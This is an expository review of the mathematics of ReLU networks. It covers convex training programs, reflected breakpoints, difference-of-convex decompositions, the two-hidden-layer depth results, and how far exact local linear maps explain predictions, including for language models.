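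They describe the program as solvable in polynomial time for data of fixed rank, which is true if the widths are fixed too. Even with their smaller exponent, the solving time grows as n to the power 3r(m₁ + 1), which is n³⁶ in this example. For deeper networks, the exponent grows with the products of the layer widths. Reducing the rank of the data shortens the solving time, but the guarantee is weaker than for two-layer networks. The objective may rise by a factor of (1 + √(m₁m₂) σ/β)², where σ is the largest singular value left out. With 100 first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron, σ has to be ten times smaller to give the same bound as in the two-layer case.

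Some convex forms avoid listing patterns. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) describes one for ReLU networks of any depth and width, based on completely positive matrices. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of products bbᵀ where the vectors b have no negative entries. These matrices form a convex cone, but checking whether a matrix belongs to it is hard in general. The difficulty therefore comes from the shape of the cone instead of the number of patterns, and according to the paper, the formulation does not make exact training possible in polynomial time.

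### Experiments with three layers

Ergen and Pilanci solved the exact program for five training points with two inputs each, and compared the optimum with the results of five SGD runs. With five branches, the best SGD run reached an objective of 0.0027, while the convex optimum was 0.0007. With 40 branches, all five runs came within 0.0002 of the optimum. As with two-layer networks, extra width helped SGD find a good solution.

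They also compared test accuracy on 21 classification data sets from the UCI repository, each with 10 to 476 examples. The networks had 40 branches with 100 first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron. The convex model did at least as well as SGD on 20 of the data sets and at least as well as Adam on 19.

The differences are small, however. The convex model beat SGD on 11 data sets and tied on nine, but each test set held only a fifth of the examples, so each win amounts to between one and four more correct predictions. Ergen and Pilanci also did not solve the exact program, which would be far too large with 100 first-layer neurons. They sampled patterns and relaxed the chamber constraints, as in their two-layer image experiments. The results suggest that this approximation is competitive on small tabular data sets, but the experiments did not test how a globally optimal three-layer network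 would perform.

In another experiment, a deeper image classifier was trained one three-layer stage at a time with the convex method. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from below 60% with one stage to almost 85% with five. However, even solving every stage exactly would not guarantee the best combination of stages.

### Reflections of the training points

With one input and one hidden layer, some optimal network changes slope only at training points. *A Library of Mirrors* (Zeger, Wang et al., 2024) shows that deeper networks can also change slope at reflections of training points. It proves that training parallel networks with the Lth-power penalty and unpenalized biases is again a Lasso problem with finitely many features.

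The clearest case uses the absolute value as the activation function. If 0 and 1 are training inputs, one of the three-layer features is

||x − 1| − 1|.

The inner absolute value folds the line at 1, so the outer one bends at both 0 and 2, where |x − 1| = 1. The feature therefore bends at 0, 1 and 2. No data point lies at 2, the reflection of 0 about 1.

A fourth layer can reflect a point that has already been reflected. For example, with training inputs −1, 0 and 2, reflecting 0 about −1 gives −2, and reflecting −2 about 2 gives a bend at 6.

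ReLU branches with one neuron in each layer never produce reflections, however deep they are, because a single ReLU cannot fold the line. With two neurons in the first hidden layer, max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x) equals |x − 1|, and a later ReLU can bend at both 0 and its reflection across 1, which is 2. The two neurons can also bend at different training points. For example, max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x − 3) equals 1 at both 0 and 4, so a later neuron that bends at 0 also bends at 4. Zeger and colleagues prove that the features of such ReLU networks include reflections, but they do not have a complete list of the features.

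Zeger and colleagues also trained small networks with Adam and very weak weight decay, and found bends at the predicted reflections. This is good evidence that ordinary training can find these features when there are few data points and one input. It is less clear that reflections help a network generalise, though they believe so. In the first example, a bend at 2 helps only if the target function has some symmetry about 1, and we can't tell from the data whether it does. Reflections also require folding, and the region counts and graph diameters measured in trained networks suggest that larger networks fold their inputs very little.

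### Attention layers

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention layer processes each token using information from the others. Zeger and Pilanci say that convex forms of attention rely on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

Let the rows of T be the vectors for the tokens, each with d entries. Ordinary attention scores every pair of tokens and then applies the softmax function, which turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Without the softmax, one attention head computes

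T W Tᵀ T V,

where W sets the scores and V determines what information each token passes on. W and V multiply each other, so the training problem is not convex. But every output is linear in the products of an entry of W with an entry of V. If we collect these products in a matrix Z and add up the matrices for all heads, the layer is linear in Z. With enough heads, the smallest weight decay that can produce a given Z equals β times its nuclear norm, which is convex. The nuclear norm favours matrices of low rank, and here the rank of Z is the number of heads the layer needs.

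This simplification removes the softmax and treats W as one matrix with its own penalty, whereas language models normally build W from separate query and key matrices. It may also need many more heads. If the token vectors and the outputs both have 768 entries, Z has about 350 billion entries. Deployed language models keep the softmax and stack many attention layers with other layers in between, so this convex form does not describe how they train.

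Recent work on language models has used the simpler two-layer theory instead. According to *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, sampling the patterns preserves the optimal solution under mild conditions, but the sample must include the patterns that an optimal network uses, which are not known in advance.

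## Networks as differences of two convex functions

Every ReLU network, however it was trained, computes a function g − h, where g and h are convex and piecewise linear.

### Splitting a network layer by layer

A convex piecewise linear function f is the maximum of its linear formulas. Suppose f equals the formula ℓ around a point x but lies below ℓ at another point y. By convexity, f would then lie below ℓ at every point strictly between x and y, which is impossible because f equals ℓ near x. So f never lies below any of its formulas, and at each input it equals one of them.

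Many ReLU networks are not convex, but there is a simple identity for a neuron whose total is a difference a − b:

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

If a and b are convex, so are max(a, b) and b. To use this in every layer, write the layer's inputs as u − v, where u and v are lists of convex functions, and write its weights as W = W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the sizes of the negative ones. The neurons' totals are then p − q, with

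p = W⁺u + W⁻v and q = W⁻u + W⁺v.

A ReLU network can be written as a difference g − h of two convex functions, which we build layer by layer. We write each layer's input as u − v, starting from u = x and v = 0, and split its weights and bias into W = W⁺ − W⁻ and b = b⁺ − b⁻, where all four parts have nonnegative entries. The layer's value before the ReLU is then p − q, with p = W⁺u + W⁻v + b⁺ and q = W⁻u + W⁺v + b⁻. Both p and q are convex because they multiply convex functions only by nonnegative numbers. Since max(p − q, 0) = max(p, q) − q, the next layer's u and v are max(p, q) and q, which are also convex. The output layer has no ReLU, so its p and q are g and h.

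In the network with seven activation regions, the first layer gives u = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)) and v = 0. Neuron 3 has weights −1 and −1 and bias 1, so p = 1 and q = s, where s = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). Therefore

max(0, 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)) = max(1, s) − s.

At (0.5, 0.25) this is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, as before. Both parts are also nondecreasing in each input, although the network's output is not.

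### The slope polytope

Writing out the four quadrants gives s = max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂). The slopes of these formulas are the corners of the unit square, and each corner sits in the same position as its quadrant:

```
(0,1) ------- (1,1)
  |             |
  |             |
(0,0) ------- (1,0)
```

Adding two convex functions adds each point of one slope polytope to each point of the other, and taking the maximum of the functions gives the convex hull of both polytopes. A square, for example, is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, which makes it a zonotope.

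For max(1, s), we treat the constant as the coefficient of a third input that always equals 1. The constant becomes the point (0, 0, 1), the square lies at height 0, and their convex hull is a pyramid. The network is the support function of the pyramid minus that of the square.

Tropical geometry studies the same objects. It replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition, so the polynomial 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ becomes max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂), which is s. The exponents of a polynomial are the points of its Newton polytope, here the same unit square. Division becomes subtraction, so a ReLU network corresponds to one polynomial divided by another. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim described networks this way in 2018. (Exponents are whole numbers, so the exact correspondence needs whole-number slopes.)

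### How many layers a maximum needs

The polytope view has been most successful on the question of how many hidden layers a network needs to represent a function. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a signed sum of maxima of n + 1 linear functions. The number of hidden layers needed to compute these maxima is therefore enough to compute every such function.

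One hidden layer can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). A network can therefore find the largest of n numbers in log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, by comparing them in pairs and repeating with the larger number from each pair. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, conjectured that no ReLU network can do it with fewer.

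Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved this with a formula for the largest of five numbers that needs two hidden layers instead of three. It is half of a signed sum of nine terms, five with a plus and four with a minus. One of the terms is

max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)).

If x₅ is the largest number, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and half of the signed sum is x₅. If x₁ is the largest, this term equals 2x₁ and the other eight cancel in pairs. The remaining cases follow by symmetry.

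The maximum and each of the nine terms are convex, yet the formula has to subtract some of the terms. According to Bakaev and colleagues, the conjecture does hold for networks with no negative weights after the first layer. Such networks can compute only convex functions, and they need three hidden layers to compute the maximum of five numbers.

Computer searches soon showed that two hidden layers can compute the largest of more numbers. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, did this for eight numbers, and Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, did it for twelve. In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs, and hence for the function of any ReLU network.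 One hidden layer cannot compute the largest of three numbers, so two is the smallest number of hidden layers that works in general.

Their proof uses slope polytopes. The polytope of a maximum of n numbers is a simplex, which is a triangle for three numbers and a tetrahedron for four. Two hidden layers can produce any pyramid over a parallelepiped (a box with slanted sides), like the pyramid in the example. Brunck and colleagues write the simplex as a signed sum of such pyramids plus polytopes of lower dimension. The lower-dimensional polytopes reduce to maxima of fewer numbers, which the proof handles by induction.

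One of their two proofs starts by enlarging the simplex. For three numbers, the simplex is a triangle. They make its sides three times as long and cut the result along three lines into three copies of the original and three parallelograms. Cutting adds no layers, because the support function of the whole is the sum of the pieces' support functions, with corrections for the overlaps. They give each parallelogram weight 1 and each triangle weight −2, and show that the weighted total is also a signed sum of pyramids. The parallelograms are sums of segments, so they count as lower-dimensional. The three triangles together contribute −6 times the original, and dividing by −6 gives the formula. With three numbers the pyramids are also triangles, so the formula gains nothing in this case, but the same steps work for any n, with n! in place of 6. This proof also exists in Lean, a language in which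 a computer checks every step.

Computing a maximum with only two hidden layers can require wide layers. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit network for any number n of inputs, but for six inputs its formula requires layers of 22 and 315,872 neurons. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) reduces these to 17 and 41. However, *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) notes that none of the known general constructions is known to have a total size polynomial in n. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that at any fixed depth the size must grow faster than n, whereas a tournament needs only about three neurons per comparison. Depth beyond two hidden layers therefore saves neurons, although two layers can already represent the same functions.

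The result also depends on fractional weights. With integer weights, a network with K hidden layers can compute the largest of n numbers only if n is at most 2ᴷ, so the old conjecture holds for such networks. *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (Cheng, 2026) shows that a network with integer weights and two hidden layers can compute twice the largest of six numbers, but not the largest number itself.

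### Many splits of the same function

If f = g − h and c is any convex function, then f = (g + c) − (h + c) is another split into convex parts. Near (0.5, 0.25) in the example, max(1, s) has slope (0, 0) and s has slope (1, 1). Adding 5 max(0, x₁) to both parts changes these slopes to (5, 0) and (6, 1), while the network's slope stays at (−1, −1). Someone who explained the network using only the first convex part would find that x₁ has no effect under the original split and a strong positive effect under the new one.

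The layer-by-layer method always gives the same split for the same weights, but two networks that compute the same function can have different splits. For the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, the method gives g = x + max(0, x) and h = max(0, x). Both g and h have a kink at 0 that the function lacks. A network that outputs x directly would give g = x and h = 0.

One remedy is to prefer the simplest split. In *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions*, Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich (2024) fix where g and h may bend and study the polyhedron of all the remaining splits. They call a split minimal if no other split has fewer pieces in one part without having more in the other. Every minimal split is a corner of the polyhedron, so the minimal split is unique if the polyhedron has only one corner. They show that this happens for some important classes of functions.

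With one input, it is enough to put every upward kink in g and every downward kink in h. With more inputs, this can fail because a crease that stops in the network may have to continue in g and h. The example network has a downward crease along x₁ = 0 that stops at x₂ = 1. In s the crease continues past that point, so max(1, s) must also bend there to cancel it. There may be more than one way to continue a crease, and searching for the simplest split of a large network means dealing with a vast number of regions. Anyone explaining a large network is therefore likely to use the layer-by-layer split, which depends on the weights.

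### Heat maps from the two parts

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) apply this split to trained image classifiers without changing their outputs. Because neither part involves subtraction, the values grow quickly with depth, to around 10¹⁸ in the late layers of VGG16, a standard image network. Zimmermann and Loho keep the values manageable by rescaling them and shifting both parts by the same amount.

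SplitGrad, SplitCAM and SplitLRP produce heat maps that show which areas of an image matter for a class. SplitGrad maps the sensitivity of g to the activations in a chosen layer. SplitCAM multiplies these sensitivities by the activations and sums the products over the layer's channels. SplitLRP passes the class score backwards, dividing it among each neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions.

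The sensitivities also explode, so for the first two methods Zimmermann and Loho subtract α times a product of absolute weights. With a single layer, for example, the sensitivity of g is W⁺, and subtracting α|W| leaves the positive weights multiplied by 1 − α and the negative ones by α. At α = 0.5 the result is half the ordinary gradient, and at α = 0 it is the true gradient of g. The best settings for VGG16 used α = 0.4, which with one layer counts positive weights 1.5 times as heavily as negative ones.

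They tested the maps on 566 images with known object outlines. The pointing game measures how often the brightest pixel of the map lies on the object. Pixel flipping removes pixels in order of brightness and measures how fast the class score drops over, in this case, the first 20% of pixels. Higher values are better for both measures. Guided Backprop and LayerCAM are established methods.

| Method on VGG16 | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
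|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 26 | 0.938 | 1.590 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 0.836 | 2.404 |
| Guided Backprop, layer 5 | 0.887 | 2.091 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 2.474 |
| Random map | 0.458 | 1.585 |

The map with the best pointing score does no better than a random map at pixel flipping, and over the first 5% of pixels it does worse. A map of the object's exact outline scores even lower, at 1.054, so this result doesn't prove that the map is wrong. But the outline also gets a perfect pointing score without any reference to the network, so a high pointing score is weak evidence that a map shows what the network used. On ResNet18, SplitCAM and LayerCAM have nearly equal pointing scores of 0.972 and 0.971.

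It is also doubtful that convexity produces the gains. In a test of SplitGrad at layer 26, the pointing score was 0.898 at α = 0.5 and rose to 0.956 at α = 0.35. At α = 0, which gives the true gradient of g, it fell to 0.401, below the random map's score. The SplitCAM setting that scored 0.938 also used a pooling rule that makes the two parts neither convex nor monotone. A separate problem is that SplitLRP's maps ranked the pixels almost the same way after Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of the last three layers with random numbers.

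Interpreting g alone also calls for caution because the network's gradient is the gradient of g minus that of h, so anything the two gradients share has no effect on the output. Zimmermann and Loho remark that the two gradients look very similar in VGG16. They suggest that the corners of the slope polytopes are visual prototypes the network has learned, but a picture of one corner may consist largely of components that cancel.

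A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems by building the split into the network. A difference of two convex networks was trained on handwritten digits, with the second network given the inverted image. The first network's gradient then highlighted strokes that were present, and the second's highlighted strokes that were missing. This is a promising way to give the two networks different roles, though so far it has been shown only on a very easy task.

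### The dispute over tropical geometry

In a footnote to *On polytopes*, Vaintrob calls the application of tropical geometry to machine learning "a total type mismatch". The discussion below the post gives two reasons. First, algebraic geometry, which includes tropical geometry, works poorly for deep compositions of functions, especially approximate ones. Second, the regions of a trained network are partly random, while algebraic geometry relies on exact quantities, such as the degree of a polynomial.

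One commenter replies that splitting a network into g − h could help because convex functions are easier to analyse, even if the split is not unique. Another proposes recording both where each boundary lies and how much the slope changes there, which would fix the main flaw in counting regions. Vaintrob answers that ordinary calculus on a smoothed function could do the same, but would reconsider if tropical geometry produced a nontrivial prediction or idea.

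The first objection is too broad, because the two-layer theorem is nontrivial and its proof handles compositions of layers. But the objection largely holds for interpretability, because the theorem is about exact computation and trained networks only approximate their targets. On a bounded set of inputs, one hidden layer can already approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, so the difference between one layer and two disappears once small errors are allowed. There is also no evidence that training produces the delicate cancellations in these constructions.

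*Hidden Monotonicity* comes closest to a counterexample, because it starts from the split and gets better localisation on VGG16. But it uses the identity for a single neuron and no theorem about polytopes, and its best results come from a compromise between the split and the ordinary gradient. The improvement may come entirely from giving positive weights extra emphasis. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the baselines, already has a setting for this, and Zimmermann and Loho fixed it so that positive weights counted 1.25 times. Tuning that setting as carefully as α would show whether the convex split contributes anything more.

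## Whether the local linear model explains a prediction

The local linear model looks like a ready-made explanation. For any input x, we can compute the formula Ax + c and read off how strongly each input affects the output. This explains the prediction if four things are true:

1. Inside its region, the network computes exactly Ax + c.
2. The region covers the changes to the input that we care about.
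3. The input coordinates mean something to us.
4. The coefficients answer the question we are asking.

The first is true of every ReLU network. The others depend on the network, the data and the question, so we have to check them case by case.

### Exact formulas and fitted ones

OpenBox (Chu et al., 2018) calculates A and c from the network's weights for every activation pattern in the training data. If a new input has a new pattern, OpenBox adds a formula for it. In a classifier, these formulas give a score for each class. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which are not linear in the input even inside one region.

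Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which needs no access to the weights. LIME makes many small random changes to an input, records the network's predictions, and fits a simple surrogate model to them, usually a linear regression. The surrogate is not guaranteed to match the network.

The comparison used two networks, each with ten hidden neurons, that classified Fashion-MNIST images. One separated ankle boots from bags, and the other separated coats from pullovers. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly. LIME's predictions were slightly off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

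Chu and colleagues also checked whether similar images get similar explanations, by comparing each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox's coefficients were identical for about half of the images, while LIME's were much less similar.

The perfect match with the network's probabilities follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the code works. The consistency result is more informative, but it depends on the networks being tiny. The 8,000 training images in each task produced only 78 patterns for boots and bags, and 23 for coats and pullovers, so neighbouring images often shared a region.

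Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) present a more recent exact method, Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*. Re3 computes the formula for one input at a time and collects statistics about the regions. In one test, they explained the same 15 examples from each data set 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 ranked the features identically every time. On a set of spam emails, the rank correlation between runs was 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features.

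Repeatability helps anyone debugging a model, but any calculation without random steps is repeatable. The test does not show whether two similar emails would get similar explanations.

### Opposite coefficients for nearly identical inputs

Suppose a network scores a patient's temperature x, in degrees Celsius, by how close it is to 37:

f(x) = −max(0, x − 37) − max(0, 37 − x).

This network has two regions, with the formula x − 37 below 37 and 37 − x above it. Patients at 36.99 and 37.01 both score −0.01, but the coefficient is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Both coefficients are correct, since a slight rise in temperature improves the first patient's score and worsens the second's. But the natural explanation of both scores is that the patient is almost exactly at the ideal temperature, which neither coefficient shows.

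A surrogate, by contrast, gives the two patients nearly the same explanation. A least-squares line fitted to the scores at all temperatures within one degree of 37.01 has a slope of about −0.015, and the corresponding line for 36.99 has a slope of 0.015. But this explanation is also misleading, because it suggests that temperature hardly matters.

The exact formula describes a single region, which is determined by the network and may be very small. A surrogate such as LIME averages over a neighbourhood that we choose, so some of its error in the clothing experiment may come from describing an area wider than one region. The formula's exactness is an advantage only if we want to know how the network behaves within that region.

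Similar reversals occur in networks trained on data. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, 2020) trained a network to separate two noisy concentric circles of points. After they merged similar regions, the coefficient of the vertical coordinate was 4.1 in the largest merged region and −3.5 in the next largest. This makes sense for a circle, since moving up takes a point away from the centre in the upper half and towards it in the lower half.

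Their remedy is to plot the coefficients from many regions side by side. If an input's coefficients are large and all have the same sign, its effect probably runs in one direction throughout the data. Mixed signs suggest a curved effect or an interaction with another input. For the temperature network, the plot would show coefficients of 1 and −1, which together are more informative than either alone.

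### How far it is to the next region

We can calculate how far from x the local model holds. If a neuron's total near x is p·x + q, its boundary is |p·x + q| / ‖p‖ from x. The smallest of these distances over all neurons is the distance from x to the edge of its region, and any shorter change to the input leaves A and c unchanged.

Barua and colleagues measured such distances for networks that identify iris species from four flower measurements, each rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. In a network with one layer of eight neurons, 73% of the test flowers were within half a unit of the nearest boundary. For these flowers, a change of half a standard deviation toward that boundary is enough to invalidate the local model.

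They report that with three hidden layers the share falls to 7% and the median distance is 0.109. These figures are less reliable because their formula divides a neuron's total by the length of its weight vector, which gives a distance in the input space only for first-layer neurons. In the earlier network with seven activation regions, for example, the point (0.5, −3) is 0.5 from the nearest boundary, but their formula gives 0.35. The correct calculation needs p, which Re3 already computes while computing A.

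Their region counts don't have this problem. The table shows how many regions contained training examples and what share of the test examples fell in the most popular region.

| Data | Inputs | Regions, one hidden layer | Regions, three hidden layers | Largest share, one layer | Largest share, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 35 | 47% | 27% |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 52 | 19% | 17% |
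| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 66 | 1,226 | 13% | 4% |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 1,456 | 67% | 5% |
| Spam emails | 57 | 195 | 1,981 | 11% | 4% |

A single formula covered two-thirds of the people in the diabetes test set when the network had one layer, but the most common formula covered one in twenty when it had three. The three-layer networks also had 28 neurons instead of eight, so depth is not the only possible cause. In the three-layer spam network, 235 of the 507 regions that contained test emails had no training emails.

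The problem is worse for images. On MNIST, ordinary networks produced between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, which Barua and colleagues describe as nearly one region per image. An exact formula that applies to only one image in the data set can't show what that image has in common with others.

These networks were small, and their boundaries may move with further training. Humayun and colleagues found that boundaries can move away from the training images late in training, which would enlarge the regions around those images. Barua and colleagues also tried standard penalties on weights and activations, but these didn't reliably reduce the number of regions and sometimes increased it.

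### Small regions with similar formulas

A region's small size matters little if neighboring regions have almost the same formulas. Sudjianto and colleagues tested this by applying one region's local model to the entire training set. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

On the circles, the formula from the largest region had an AUC of 0.74 inside that region but 0.50 on the whole data set, which is no better than chance. By contrast, a network that predicts which home loans will default had 62 regions, but one linear formula captured most of what it had learned. The formula from its largest region had an AUC of 0.79 in that region and 0.83 overall, close to the full network's 0.85.

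Counting regions would not have revealed this difference. Another network, which used 35 inputs to assess credit applications, had 7,423 regions for about 7,900 training applicants, and 98% of these regions contained only one applicant or only one outcome. Even so, a single logistic regression predicted about as well as the network.

Sudjianto and colleagues use this similarity to merge regions:

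1. They represent each region by the average of its training examples, and link regions whose averages are close together.
2. They repeatedly join linked regions that have similar coefficients and constants.
3. They attach groups with few examples, for instance fewer than 30, to the nearest large group.
4. They fit a new linear or logistic regression to the data in each group.

On the home loans, this reduced 62 regions to three groups and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group held 85% of the loans, and its most important inputs were the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. In a smaller group, where 90% of the borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. A lender could check three models like these by hand.

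The fourth step, however, is not exact. The new regressions fit the training data but no longer reproduce the network's outputs, so they replace the network more than they explain it. If the replacement predicts as well as the network, as with the loans, we can simply use it. On the circles, merging lowered the average test AUC over 100 repetitions from 0.917 to 0.872, even with about nine groups, so the simpler model had lost part of what the network had learned.

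Sudjianto and colleagues also report p-values and confidence intervals for the merged coefficients. These are probably too optimistic, because the same training data was used to form the groups and then to test the coefficients.

*Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) similarly treats the network as dividing the data into clusters, each with its own measure of how important every feature is.

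### Inputs that mean something

The home loan example works partly because lenders already reason about each input. They expect borrowers with higher credit scores to default less often, so they can check whether a coefficient has the right sign. Sudjianto and colleagues note that regulated banks must make such checks before using a model. Arcadia Science has applied exact linear maps to models of gene expression and of the link between genotype and phenotype, where individual inputs can also be meaningful.

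A pixel usually has no such meaning. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the coefficients for boots and bags were readable and highlighted the boot's ankle and heel. For coats and pullovers, the network was more accurate than logistic regression, but its coefficients were cluttered and hard to understand.

Chu and colleagues then retrained the coat and pullover network with constraints that favour sparse, non-negative weights. The coefficients now picked out the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. Test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%, whereas the same constraints cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 83.9% to 79.1% at best. Coefficients can therefore be made readable with little loss of accuracy, though this was an easy task for a small network.

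It also helps that Fashion-MNIST centers each item and shows it from the same angle, so a given pixel often falls on the same part of the garment. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel might show a face in one picture and a wall in the next.

One way around this is to start from features instead of pixels. Barua and colleagues trained networks whose convolutional layers turn each image into 128 features, and applied Re3 only to the layers after that. On MNIST this reduced the number of regions to between 3,227 and 6,623, which made the regions larger. But the coefficients now apply to learned features, and someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

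### What a coefficient can answer

A coefficient directly measures how much the output would change if its input changed slightly and the others stayed fixed, but people who ask for an explanation often want to know something else.

They may ask how much an input contributed to the prediction. Re3 calculates this by multiplying the input's coefficient by its value, so the answer depends on where the scale has its zero. For the patient at 36.99 degrees, the temperature contributes 36.99 and the constant contributes −37. For the patient at 37.01, the temperature contributes −37.01 and the constant contributes 37. If we record the temperature as a difference from 37, it contributes −0.01 for both patients and the constant is zero, although the network's predictions don't change.

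Barua and colleagues standardise the inputs, so an input at its training-data average becomes zero and contributes nothing, whatever its coefficient. This baseline is sensible, but another would give different contributions from the same exact formula.

They also describe Re3's contributions to the class probabilities as exact, but Re3 gets from scores to probabilities using the derivative of the softmax, which is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a classifier gives one of its two classes a score of 2 and the other 0, and a single input accounts for the whole score of 2. The first class then has a probability of 0.88. The derivative assigns 0.21 of this to the input, but setting the input to zero would lower the probability by 0.38, to 0.5.

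Another common question is what would have to change for the decision to go the other way. We can answer this with the local model only if the decision changes before the input leaves its region. Otherwise we have to recompute A and c each time the input enters a new region. Chu and colleagues also explain predictions using the coefficients of the neurons that form the region's sides, which helps a little. These coefficients show why an input belongs to its region, but a region in a large network can have very many sides.

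Correlated inputs are harder to change one at a time. Suppose a local model is 5x₁ − 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two measures of income that almost always rise together by similar amounts. The score then rises with income, even though the coefficient of −4, read alone, suggests that a higher income counts against an applicant. Sudjianto and colleagues recognise this problem and add a penalty on the coefficients when they refit models with many inputs.

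Finally, the coefficients describe only the network. If the coefficient of the credit score is negative, a higher score lowers the predicted risk of default, but a borrower who finds a way to raise the score doesn't necessarily become more likely to repay.

### Linear maps from language models

Most language models don't have linear regions, because they use smooth activations, normalisation and attention. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) nevertheless gives a way to write a model's output for a given text as an exact linear function of its input.

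A language model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The method uses the fact that every later step multiplies some vector by factors that themselves depend on the input. Golden calculates these factors for one text and then holds them fixed:

- In the Swish activation, Golden freezes the factor 1/(1 + e^(−t)) that multiplies t.
- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden freezes the size.
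- In attention, Golden freezes the weights that the softmax produces.

The remaining computation is linear. Many of these models have no biases, so the output has no constant term and is the sum J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + …, where each matrix Jᵢ multiplies one token's embedding xᵢ. In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 entries, so each matrix has about 9.4 million entries. The published version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision, for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

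This map is not the derivative, even for a single Swish neuron. At t = 1 the output is 0.731. Freezing the sigmoid factor gives the map 0.731t, which reproduces that output, but the true slope is 0.928 because the factor also grows with t. If t increases to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094, while the derivative predicts a rise of 0.093 and the frozen map only 0.073. The difference is starker for normalisation, where doubling the input vector leaves the true output unchanged but doubles the frozen map's output.

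The map is also valid only at a single input, not on a region around it. In a ReLU network, the frozen factors would be the zeros and ones of the activation pattern, which stay the same for nearby inputs. In a language model, they change with every change to the input. Golden therefore calls the map "pointwise linear" and says it would be extremely different a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for text, since the embeddings of real words are separate points and there is little reason to explore the space between them. But replacing one word moves the input from one point to another, and the map for the original sentence doesn't predict the result.

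Matching the network exactly at one input is a weak requirement. For a single token with embedding x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² also maps x to y exactly, and we can compute it from x and y alone. Golden's map is more worth studying because it comes from the network's weights.

The explanation a local linear model gives depends on which factors we freeze. Suppose part of a model computes x₁x₂/(1 + e^(−x₁)), a simple case of the gated activation in Llama. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the output is 0.731. Golden's rule for this activation freezes everything except x₂, so x₂ gets a coefficient of 0.731 and x₁ gets zero. If we froze x₂ and the exponential factor instead, x₁ would get 0.731 and x₂ would get zero. Both maps give exactly 0.731 at this input. Freezing the attention weights similarly hides any influence a word has on which other words receive attention.

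Golden studied the maps with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength. A few pairs dominated. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so a value near 1 means that one pair accounts for nearly all of that sum. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Each map applies to only one text, so this doesn't show that a model uses only a few directions overall.

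Readers can't interpret the entries of an embedding, so Golden translated the directions into the closest words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest input directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some unrelated words. The output directions matched plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Golden also computed a map for each layer's output. The words from the early layers were unintelligible. In Qwen 3 14B, words about bridges and roads were clear by layer 25, and the predicted word, "only", became prominent in later layers.

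The words give an informative picture of how a prediction takes shape, but they depend on Golden's choice of prompts and on a search for the nearest match. The best evidence that the maps capture something the model uses comes from a steering experiment, which changes a model's output by altering its internal values. Golden computed the map at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt about a trip to Arizona, placed a trail of that name in the Grand Canyon.

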